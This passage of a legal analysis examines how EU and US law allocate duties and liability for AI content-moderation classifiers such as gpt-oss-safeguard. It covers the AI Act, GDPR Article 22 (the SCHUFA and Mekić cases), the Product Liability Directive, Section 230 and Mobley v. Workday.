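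Article 25(4) also has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. As CERRE points out, a provider that is exempt from the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) might therefore still have to give assistance under Article 25(4) when a customer builds its classifier into a high-risk system. The provider could fairly complain about having to support a use it had prohibited, but the employees would be safer if someone who knew the model's weaknesses had to disclose them.

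Suppliers don't have to make such an agreement for tools, services, processes or components that they release to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless these are general-purpose AI models. OpenAI could therefore rely on this exception for gpt-oss-safeguard only if it isn't a general-purpose AI model.

### Is gpt-oss-safeguard a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. A fixed-taxonomy classifier is almost certainly too narrow to qualify.

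gpt-oss-safeguard is a closer call. It has only one task, but the policy it applies can be about almost anything. An employer could define any job application that shows less than three years' experience as a violation and have a crude recruitment filter. OpenAI also made the model from a general-purpose one, and it writes text. The definition depends on what a model can do, however its maker puts it on the market, so gpt-oss-safeguard may well qualify.

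For most general-purpose models, Article 53 would then require the maker to give developers who build the model into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. But it exempts open-source models from this requirement if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose systemic risk. If gpt-oss-safeguard meets those conditions, OpenAI only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, neither of which would help the forum predict wrongful blocking.

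Classifying the model as general-purpose would not add any documentation requirements under Article 53, but OpenAI would lose its open-source exception under Article 25(4) and would need a written agreement with anyone who built a high-risk system on the model. This requirement seems hard to meet when the model is downloaded, since the builder may never contact OpenAI.

Reed and colleagues note that even where the duty to supply documentation applies, the information is generic. A maker must record known biases in the training data but doesn't have to predict the risks of each customer's use. The duty is also owed only to those who build systems, so a forum that only uses a finished hosted classifier isn't entitled to the documentation.

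Many classifier companies fine-tune another company's general-purpose model (train it further on their own examples). Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission's rough threshold for creating a new general-purpose model this way is a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a large model to classify posts normally takes far less. The company is then the provider of its classifier, while the original model's maker keeps the duties for the general-purpose model.

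### When an update counts as a substantial modification

The rules on substantial modification apply only to high-risk systems. The forum's classifier is not high-risk, so its provider can make a change that doubles the number of wrongful blocks without those rules applying.

The same update could matter for the company's monitoring system. The policy is unchanged, and so is the intended purpose, but the new model could affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the average employee is wrongly flagged about 250 times a year instead of 125. CERRE considers a similar case where a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool and significantly changes its accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original conformity assessment had anticipated such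 a change.

This gives whoever writes the assessment considerable control. If the plan allows for model updates that keep the false-positive rate below 1.5%, the update falls outside it and probably requires a new assessment. If the plan allows anything up to 3%, the update may not need one, although the employees get just as many wrong flags. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, and suggests that regulators could require periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

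Deployers can modify a system too. In another of CERRE's examples, an employer uses a setting supplied by the vendor to lower the score that applicants need to be shortlisted. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has altered the code or the training data. If the company lowered its threshold for flagging employees, it could also face the question of whether it had modified the system.

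A planned update can also affect other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others. If the vendor recalibrates those scores under an approved plan, the other systems may perform worse, although nobody has changed them.

Article 25(1) also covers a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the company has become the provider of its monitoring system, a literal reading could make the classifier's original provider responsible for the whole system because it replaced the model. The original provider would object that it had only updated its own product and didn't know how the company was using it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the matter.

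### When the duties begin

The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for Annex III uses, including the monitoring of workers and students, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

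The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems may still change. The Commission has said it will adopt them by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The guidelines won't be binding, but Secure Privacy expects market regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation.

Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that set up its monitoring system in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Replacing the model might count as such a change, and the provider of a hosted classifier decides when that happens.

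## When a classifier's score counts as the decision under data protection law

The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't cover the woman who wrote the recovery story, because the forum's classifier isn't high-risk. She may have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

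An organisation can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on health data, which a post about self-harm usually contains, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

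Article 22 has no exemption for small organisations. If it covers the blocked story, the volunteers must have a person reconsider the post when the author asks, even though the Digital Services Act excuses them from running a complaints system. If five authors a day asked, the reviews would take ten minutes, while reviewing all 189 blocked posts would take more than six hours.

These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. The forum is a controller, and a provider that only scores the posts it receives is normally the forum's processor. If the provider also uses the posts for its own purposes, it is probably a controller for that use. Hive's terms, for example, allow it to use the posts to improve its services.

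### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

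The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in her protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by working through the three conditions in Article 22:

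- **A decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person.
- **Solely automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and nobody disputed this.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

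The CJEU concluded that a credit agency's automated score is itself the decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. The agency may then produce the score only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

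### Does the ruling cover a classifier provider?

The CJEU was ruling on credit scores, so anyone applying its test to content moderation has to argue by analogy. The forum blocks every post that scores above 0.8, so it relies on the score even more heavily than the banks did. There is also a similar gap, because the provider hasn't blocked anything and the forum can't explain how a hosted model reached its score. OpenAI's advice to treat scores as signals resembles SCHUFA's claim that its customers decide, but the CJEU looked at what the banks did with the score.

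If the volunteers read all 189 flagged posts carefully, they would block only about 90, and it would be hard to argue that the score had determined the result. If they approved nearly every flag without reading the post, the score would determine the result. The same classifier's score could therefore count as the decision for one customer and only inform a human decision for another, and the provider may not know how each customer uses its scores.

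The main objection concerns the two parties' roles. The question before the CJEU was about a score that one controller sends to another. A classifier provider usually has less control over the data and its use than SCHUFA did:

| | SCHUFA | Hosted, fixed taxonomy | Hosted, policy-following | Model run by the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the personal data | SCHUFA | Forum | Forum | Forum |
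| Who defines what the score measures | SCHUFA | Provider | Mostly the forum | Mostly the forum |
| Likely role of the score's maker | Controller | Processor, though arguably a controller | Processor | None |

The analogy is most convincing for a fixed-taxonomy classifier, because the provider has decided what counts as self-harm and sells that same definition to every customer. It is weaker when the forum writes the policy. A policy-following model still influences the result, as the tests on Bluesky's rules showed, but training a model is different from deciding why and how to process a particular member's post.

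If the provider is only a processor, the forum is the controller for both the scoring and the blocking. The author then doesn't need the SCHUFA ruling, because an automatic block is the forum's own decision. She can hold the forum responsible, but it still may not know enough to answer her.

Treating the provider as the decision-maker would give a user whose post was removed a second party to ask for an explanation, but only the forum could restore the post. The provider would also need a legal basis for making automated decisions from the health data of people it has never dealt with, which might lead it to refuse support forums as customers. Requiring the provider to help the forum explain the score would avoid this problem and give the user most of the same benefit.

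### The restriction of Danny Mekić's account

The best-known European case on automated moderation and Article 22 began on 11 October 2023, when Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate, posted on X (formerly Twitter) about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account.

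His account no longer appeared as a suggestion when people tried to mention him, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of users who didn't follow him. Leiden University (2025) reports that he learned of this from other users. X reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction on 16 October, again without telling him.

On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on the first of Mekić's two cases, which was brought under the GDPR. X argued that it had not made an automated decision, because people had set the system's parameters. The court answered that no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. It said that human review counts only when someone with the authority to change the decision considers all the relevant information. On this reasoning, the forum couldn't avoid Article 22 by pointing out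 that its volunteers had written the policy and chosen the threshold.

The court also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly because it reduced his reach on an account he used professionally. The court added that X might have reported him to NCMEC, a US child-protection organisation, which could have led to criminal complaints and a ban on entering the United States. Later in the decision, however, the court found too little evidence that X had made such a report.

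The member who posted the recovery story has a weaker case on this point. The court relied on guidelines from European data protection authorities, under which an effect is significant if it could considerably change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it lasts a long time, or if it leads to exclusion. Blocking one post and restoring it the next day probably doesn't qualify, but automatically suspending her account for months probably would if she lost her main source of support. The member who read the post encouraging self-harm can't use Article 22, because the classifier assessed another person's post and made no decision about him.

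The court accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform, and criticised X only for telling Mekić too little about the restriction on his account. It held that X should have informed him when it imposed the restriction and, when he asked, explained the factors behind it in enough detail for him to contest it. The court gave X one month to provide the information, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X also had to disclose his "reputation scores", his account labels and the entries in Guano, its log of actions taken on an account.

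X also had to tell Mekić which third parties had received his data. The forum's members could make the same request to find out which company's classifier had processed their posts, although the Digital Services Act doesn't require a platform to name the company.

The next day, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on his second case, a small claim based on the Digital Services Act and his contract with X. The court held that X had broken Article 17 by failing to give him an adequate statement of reasons. It rejected X's argument about the volume of posts because the Act expects more of large platforms. But it refused to formally declare the breach, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and hadn't claimed that the delay harmed him. It ordered X to give him an effective contact point, with a penalty of €100 a day up to €100,000.

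Mekić also received $1.87, the price of about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that this is the first award of damages under the Act that he knows of, but the court awarded the money for breach of contract. X had relied on terms that let it suspend paid services at any time and for any reason, but the court found those terms unfair to a consumer. The forum couldn't use this argument against Hive's right to change its services without notice, because the directive the court applied protects only consumers.

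A court in Ghent, Belgium, also treated hidden restrictions as a data protection matter. It found that Meta had failed to tell a user about its automated decision-making, the logic behind it and its consequences, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

### X's appeal

In August 2024, X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that the district court then upheld the penalties because X could have complied and chose not to. Mekić had told X that he wouldn't collect the money for the time being.

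X also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, claiming that they contained trade secrets, and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full notes and considered each kind of redaction separately. They rejected most of the redactions because X had cited a general risk that people would evade its systems but had not shown how these particular labels would help anyone do so. X could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, but not the dates, because the times might show bots how quickly its systems respond.

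The ruling took effect immediately. Claudia van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, told the Dutch parliament as state secretary for justice that the ruling applied the existing right of access without reinterpreting it. In all these rulings the courts treated the detection system as X's own, so they didn't have to decide what duties an outside provider would have.

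### What the person must be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the company had assessed her.

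The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (judgment quoted in the blog datenschutz notizen). The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for her to understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula doesn't meet this standard, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

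The forum could give the recovery story's author this kind of explanation by telling her that the classifier scored her post 0.83 for encouraging self-harm, that the forum blocks posts above 0.8, and that the score drops to 0.6 if the sentence saying that cutting had calmed her down is removed. The volunteers can get the 0.6 figure from the same deletion test that an auditor would use, as long as the same model is still available.

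The test shows that the sentence affected the result, but not why the model classified it as encouragement. The model's written reasoning may not explain this either, because it isn't necessarily what the model "actually applied".

### When the provider claims a trade secret

A controller can't simply withhold part of the explanation because it regards that part as a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the controller must take the matter to an authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. This process works well when the company that made the score is also the controller, because it has the information to hand over.

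When the provider is a processor, the forum has to give the explanation but may not have the information, and the CJEU's procedure doesn't entitle the forum to see the provider's secrets. However, under the GDPR, their contract must require the provider to help the forum answer people's requests, as far as possible. The volunteers can use that duty to ask which model version scored the post and what instructions the provider's software added to their policy. If the provider refuses, the author can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand information from processors as well as controllers.

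The provider could probably keep its model's weights secret, since the author could learn almost nothing about her post from them. The Amsterdam District Court likewise said that Mekić had no right to the algorithm itself. But if other courts followed the Amsterdam appeal ruling, a provider would need a specific reason to refuse to confirm a score or a model version. A clause like Hive's ban on disclosing output wouldn't by itself justify a refusal, because the forum can't sign away a member's GDPR rights.

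### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would also have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have made automatic blocking easier to justify under a platform's terms of use.

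The change had not become law by June 2026. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise text in February. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's approach for leaving too much to regulators' interpretation.

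The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, is a separate law. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) explains that the EU split it from the rest of the package because some of the AI Act's deadlines fell in August. That law left Article 22 unchanged, so the SCHUFA test still applies to the original text.

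## Who can be made to pay for a wrong classification

If the member who read the post encouraging self-harm then injured himself, he may need money for treatment and lost earnings. Data protection law doesn't help him, but in the European Union a new law may let him claim that money directly from the provider. In the United States, a 1996 statute protects the makers of content filters, although its wording fits claims about wrongly blocked content much better than claims about harmful content that a filter missed.

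### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage from defective products, even if nobody was careless. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

Under the European Union's directive, software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, so a hosted classifier is a product. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's articles, AI providers are manufacturers, and a business can be liable for a product it gives away. The directive therefore probably covers OpenAI's free moderation service.

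Information isn't a product under the directive. The recitals give media files, e-books and bare source code as examples, and a written policy seems similar. If the classifier misread a clear policy and let the encouraging post through, the fault lies in the software. But the directive might not apply if the post got through because a provider's ready-made template didn't mention that kind of encouragement, since the fault would then lie in a text. The member could reply that the template is part of the classifier's instructions for use, which courts must consider when deciding whether a product is defective.

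The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenAI charges nothing for gpt-oss-safeguard, but a court might still treat the release as a commercial activity. If the exemption applies and a company builds the model into a commercial moderation tool, that company, not OpenAI, is liable for the model's defects.

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type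 in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. The update that halved the forum's missed harms and doubled its wrongful blocks changed the classifier's performance but made injuries less likely, so it may not qualify. An update that made the classifier miss more encouragement of self-harm might qualify, because it would increase the risk of injury.

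The member also needs a national law, because a directive doesn't normally give one private party a claim against another. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey from early November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished passing their laws, and that 13 countries, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany's rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December.

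### Which losses count

The directive compensates only some kinds of damage:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Missed post | Blocked recovery story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Yes | The reader hurts himself | Hard to connect with the block |
| Medically recognised psychological damage | Yes | The reader develops a condition that needs treatment | Only if the block made the author ill |
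| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Destruction of data not used for work | Yes | No | Only if nobody can recover the post |
| Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination | Not on its own | No | Lost income, or repeated blocking of one group's posts |

The recitals describe psychological damage as something that a medical professional certifies, that affects a person's general health and that could require treatment, so distress alone isn't enough. If the member meets this standard, he can claim compensation for his material losses, and for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

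The user who wrote the recovery story has almost no claim. The forum can restore her post at no cost, so she hasn't lost any data. If it deleted her only copy, she would still have to put a monetary value on a personal story. A platform whose classifier kept mistaking reclaimed slurs for abuse might be discriminating against a community, but members of that community would have to claim under another law.

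Only natural persons can claim, so the forum can't recover the donations it lost when members left. (Deployers can still ask a provider to share the cost of compensating a member, if they were liable for it themselves.)

Under this directive, then, the provider risks some liability for harmful posts the classifier misses, but hardly any for harmless posts it flags. The forum's update missed less harm but blocked more harmless posts, so the provider's lawyers could see it as an improvement, whatever the volunteers thought of it.

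### When a missed post is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A classifier can therefore fail to enforce a forum's policy without being defective, for example by missing a swear word that the policy forbids. Missing a post that encourages self-harm is more serious because it falls short of both the policy and ordinary expectations of safety.

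When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A classifier that its provider advertises for detecting self-harm content seems to be this kind of product. A model that can enforce whatever policy a customer chooses is a less clear case, since some customers will use it only to keep posts on topic.

But even a good classifier misses some violating posts. If every miss were a defect, the forum alone would encounter ten a day, and no provider could meet the standard. Courts will presumably expect reasonable performance. The provider can't rule out a defect by publishing a recall of 90% or warning that scores may be wrong, because under the recitals warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider's description of the product still matters, as does any use it could reasonably foresee.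 OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it couldn't foresee automatic filtering when it suggests filtering content in its own guide.

The member also can't prove a defect just by showing that a newer model would have flagged the post, because Article 7 rules out calling a product defective only because a better one exists. A pattern of misses would be stronger evidence. Suppose the provider sold the classifier for English and Dutch, and tests showed that it caught 90% of English posts encouraging self-harm but only 40% of Dutch ones. A Dutch member could fairly say that he was entitled to expect more, even though no single miss proved it.

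### Updates within the provider's control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The provider of a hosted classifier can't use this defence for an update it controls. If an unannounced update made the model worse at recognising encouragement of self-harm, the provider would be liable as if it had originally sold the model with that defect.

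The defence also fails if the product is defective because it lacks updates needed to keep it safe. If the provider has known for months about the coded emoji for a method of self-harm and hasn't retrained its model, the member could argue that the missing update made the classifier defective. The provider would reply that the recital on this rule discusses only cybersecurity weaknesses and states that the directive imposes no duty to supply updates. But the article itself refers to safety in general, so the member has a reasonable argument.

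Pinning complicates this because, if the provider had released a fix and the forum had chosen to stay on the old version, the provider could argue that installing the fix was beyond its control. That argument is weaker if the provider hosts both versions and could have switched the forum to the new one, but switching it would have defeated the purpose of pinning.

There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the provider itself knew. A provider might use this defence for an emoji code that appeared yesterday. It would be much less convincing six months later, because the relevant period lasts as long as the provider controls the product. (Member states can remove this defence for some kinds of product.)

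### The maker of the product and the maker of a part

Whom the member can sue depends partly on how the deployer built its moderation system. The volunteers run a service without payment, and the directive doesn't apply to services as such, so the classifier is the product and its provider is the manufacturer. If the provider is outside the EU, the member can also sue its importer or authorised representative, where it has one.

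The company with 200 employees that runs the larger support community, by contrast, has arguably developed a product for its own use and put it into service commercially if it combined the classifier with its own policy, threshold and blocking software. The classifier would be a component of that product. If a defect in the classifier makes the whole product defective, the member can claim the full amount from either the company or the provider.

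A deployer may also become a manufacturer by changing the model. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on a company's own data could be a substantial modification. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-safeguard on a community's old posts could therefore make a commercial deployer liable as its manufacturer. Rewriting the policy is less likely to have this effect, because the classifier is designed to accept new policies.

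The maker of a component has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave to the component's maker. Suppose the encouraging post scored 0.75 and the company blocked only posts above 0.8. The provider could argue that its component worked and that the threshold caused the miss. The defence fits a bad policy less well, because the article refers to instructions given to the component's manufacturer, while the company gives its policy to a model that is already running. If the classifier is the whole product, the provider can't use this defence and would have to argue that the classifier wasn't defective.

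Under the directive, the provider must pay the member the same compensation even if other people contributed to the injury, as the person who wrote the encouraging post did and the volunteers perhaps did by choosing a high threshold. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was himself at fault. The directive doesn't address whether a vulnerable person's act of self-harm counts as fault, so the court would have to decide.

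If the member sues the company, the company will probably also rely on the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts that don't know about illegal content. He would answer that his claim concerns a defective moderation system, not the post. The recitals discuss that protection only for online sales, so they don't resolve the conflict. A provider that only scores posts normally isn't a host, so it may have less protection than the platform that displayed the post if someone sues over harm the classifier missed.

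### Proving it

To connect the defect with his injury, the member must show that a sound classifier would have flagged the post, that the forum would then have blocked it before he read it, and that he would not have hurt himself anyway. Average error rates won't establish the first point. If the forum's new model catches everything the old one caught, it also catches half of what the old one missed, so it has only an even chance of catching a post chosen at random from those misses. The member needs to test this particular post on this particular version.

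Under Article 9, once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. Under the recitals, this can include documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. He could ask the provider for a summary of its past tests on posts about self-harm, though it is less clear that he could make it run new ones. If a provider disobeys the order, the court must presume that the classifier was defective, unless the provider proves otherwise.

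The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the member shows that they are likely. The recitals name machine learning as a reason proof may be difficult, and the member doesn't have to explain how the model works. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which would make the presumption easier to obtain there. Another presumption applies to products that break mandatory safety rules, but the AI Act sets few such rules for ordinary content classifiers.

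These disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case. If the member sues only the provider, they don't cover the forum's policy, its threshold or its record of what it did with the score. If he sues only the company, they don't cover the provider's model and test results. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises a parliamentary hearing on the German government's draft. Felix Methmann, a consumer representative, criticised the draft for not letting claimants demand evidence from third parties. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, doubted that Germany had the power to add such a right.

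The member would be wise to sue everyone who might be liable, so that the court sees both halves of the evidence. But he can't use the directive to sue a volunteer forum that falls outside its scope. The volunteers may well hand over their logs anyway, since a finding against the provider would help them, but they may have deleted the logs by then. The member has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, and few self-harm forums should want to keep every post and score for that long.

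### Recourse after the member is paid

Suppose the company pays the member €50,000. It can seek a contribution from the provider, and national law determines how much. If the court found the provider 60% responsible, the company would recover €30,000. An audit that separates policy errors from misreadings could help the court choose the percentage, but it wouldn't settle how to divide responsibility for an error that either party could have prevented.

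Article 15 stops the provider from using its contractual liability cap against the member. The cap may still apply between the provider and the company. The directive expressly lets a software maker with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover agree with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't seek recourse from it. A large provider's customer could argue that this exception would be pointless if providers of any size could make the same agreement. The provider could reply that the directive leaves recourse to national law. The first argument seems better to me in principle, but a court could reasonably accept either.

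The volunteers aren't liable under the directive, so the provider has no right of recourse against them under Article 14. But its terms of use may include an indemnity, which Article 15 doesn't clearly forbid because it doesn't affect the member's compensation. The provider could pay the member his full €50,000 and then claim that amount from the forum. It is unclear whether a national court would enforce such a term against volunteers.

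### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims. It would have applied to users of AI as well as suppliers, so it might have reached a deployer that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

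The proposal would have covered harm from posts that a classifier failed to flag. ETO AGORA's *AI Liability Directive* includes damage from an AI system's failure to produce an output it should have produced, and a warning about the encouraging post would be such an output. If the member had proved that the forum or the provider was at fault, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the classifier's mistake.

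The withdrawal of the proposed AI liability directive probably hurt claimants less than it seems. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, describes the disclosure powers as applying to high-risk systems, and most content classifiers aren't high-risk. For other systems, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the presumption of causation would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also left the definition of fault to national law.

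National rules therefore govern the claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Verfassungsblog points to pure financial loss and infringements of personality rights, such as the right to one's reputation. Rules of evidence and definitions of fault differ between countries, so the same facts can produce different results in Germany and France. A claimant might prove a provider's fault by showing that it released an update without testing it on older examples of self-harm. A forum might be at fault if it ignored a precise report of the post for a week.

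The woman who wrote the recovery story is more likely to have a claim against the platform than against the provider. She has a contract with the platform and may also have a claim for a breach of the Digital Services Act or data protection law. But she may have lost as little as Danny Mekić, who received $1.87 for his loss.

### Section 230 and filter makers in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress added in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post and from liability for moderating it. The moderation protection is in Section 230(c)(2). Paragraph (A) covers services and users that restrict material in good faith because they consider it obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) covers those that give others "the technical means to restrict access" to such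 material, and it doesn't mention good faith. If the author of the recovery story sued in the United States, the forum would rely on (A) and the provider on (B).

The closest precedents for suing a filter's maker involve security software. Zango offered videos, games and music to people who agreed to see advertising. Kaspersky's security program blocked Zango's software as a threat, and Zango sued for interference with its business, among other claims. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230(c)(2)(B) protected Kaspersky.

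The court interpreted the law broadly, holding that Kaspersky qualified for protection because its customers' programs fetched updates from its servers. The protection also covered blocking material that either the filter's maker or its user considered objectionable. Zango had not properly raised the argument that its software wasn't objectionable. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a filter maker could abuse such broad immunity to block competitors.

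In 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its program began labelling products from Enigma, a competing maker of security software, as potentially unwanted and blocking them. Enigma accused Malwarebytes of doing this to suppress competition. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the immunity doesn't cover blocking a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. The court didn't limit "otherwise objectionable" to material resembling obscenity or violence, so filters for spam and malware can still qualify.

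The case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2023 over whether Malwarebytes' labels could support a false advertising claim. The court held that a security company can be making a factual claim that a court can test when it calls a competitor's program "malicious" and a "threat". The decision allowed Enigma to continue its lawsuit but didn't establish that the labels were false.

Neither exception helps the writer of the recovery story much, because she doesn't compete with the provider. She could instead argue that the immunity doesn't apply, because it covers tools for restricting material that the provider or user "considers" objectionable, and the forum's policy expressly allows recovery stories. The provider would answer that it supplied a tool for finding objectionable posts and that every such tool makes mistakes. This is the better argument, since an immunity that disappeared with every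 false positive would give filter makers little protection. Even if she won this point, she would still need a legal claim, and US law gives her no general right to have a private forum publish her post.

Her position might be slightly different if the forum had downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Zango*, Kaspersky's continuing connection to its customers helped bring it within the statute. A provider that releases a model once and has no further contact with the deployer has a weaker, though still possible, claim to coverage.

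Section 230(c)(1) will probably protect the forum from a suit by the member who read the encouraging post, because another user wrote it. If he sued the provider, it would argue that he was suing it for making a filter available, which (B) protects. He would answer that the paragraph protects companies from complaints about restricting content, while his complaint is that the filter failed to restrict it. Zango and Enigma both sued because a program had blocked them, so neither case settles this. Even if the provider had no immunity, he would have to persuade a state court that it owed a duty of care to someone it had never dealt with, or that its hosted classifier was a defective product.

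### Could the provider be the forum's agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that a provider might also be held liable as an agent of its deployers. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the ruling in its discussion of responsibility for automated conduct.

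The court ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject. He alleged that the software took part in the decision rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

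The factual reasoning applies well to policy-following classifiers. The forum relies on the provider's model to decide whether a post encourages self-harm, and the models' differing results under Bluesky's policy undercut any claim that a provider merely applies its customers' rules. The argument is weaker for a simple keyword filter, which only follows the deployer's instructions.

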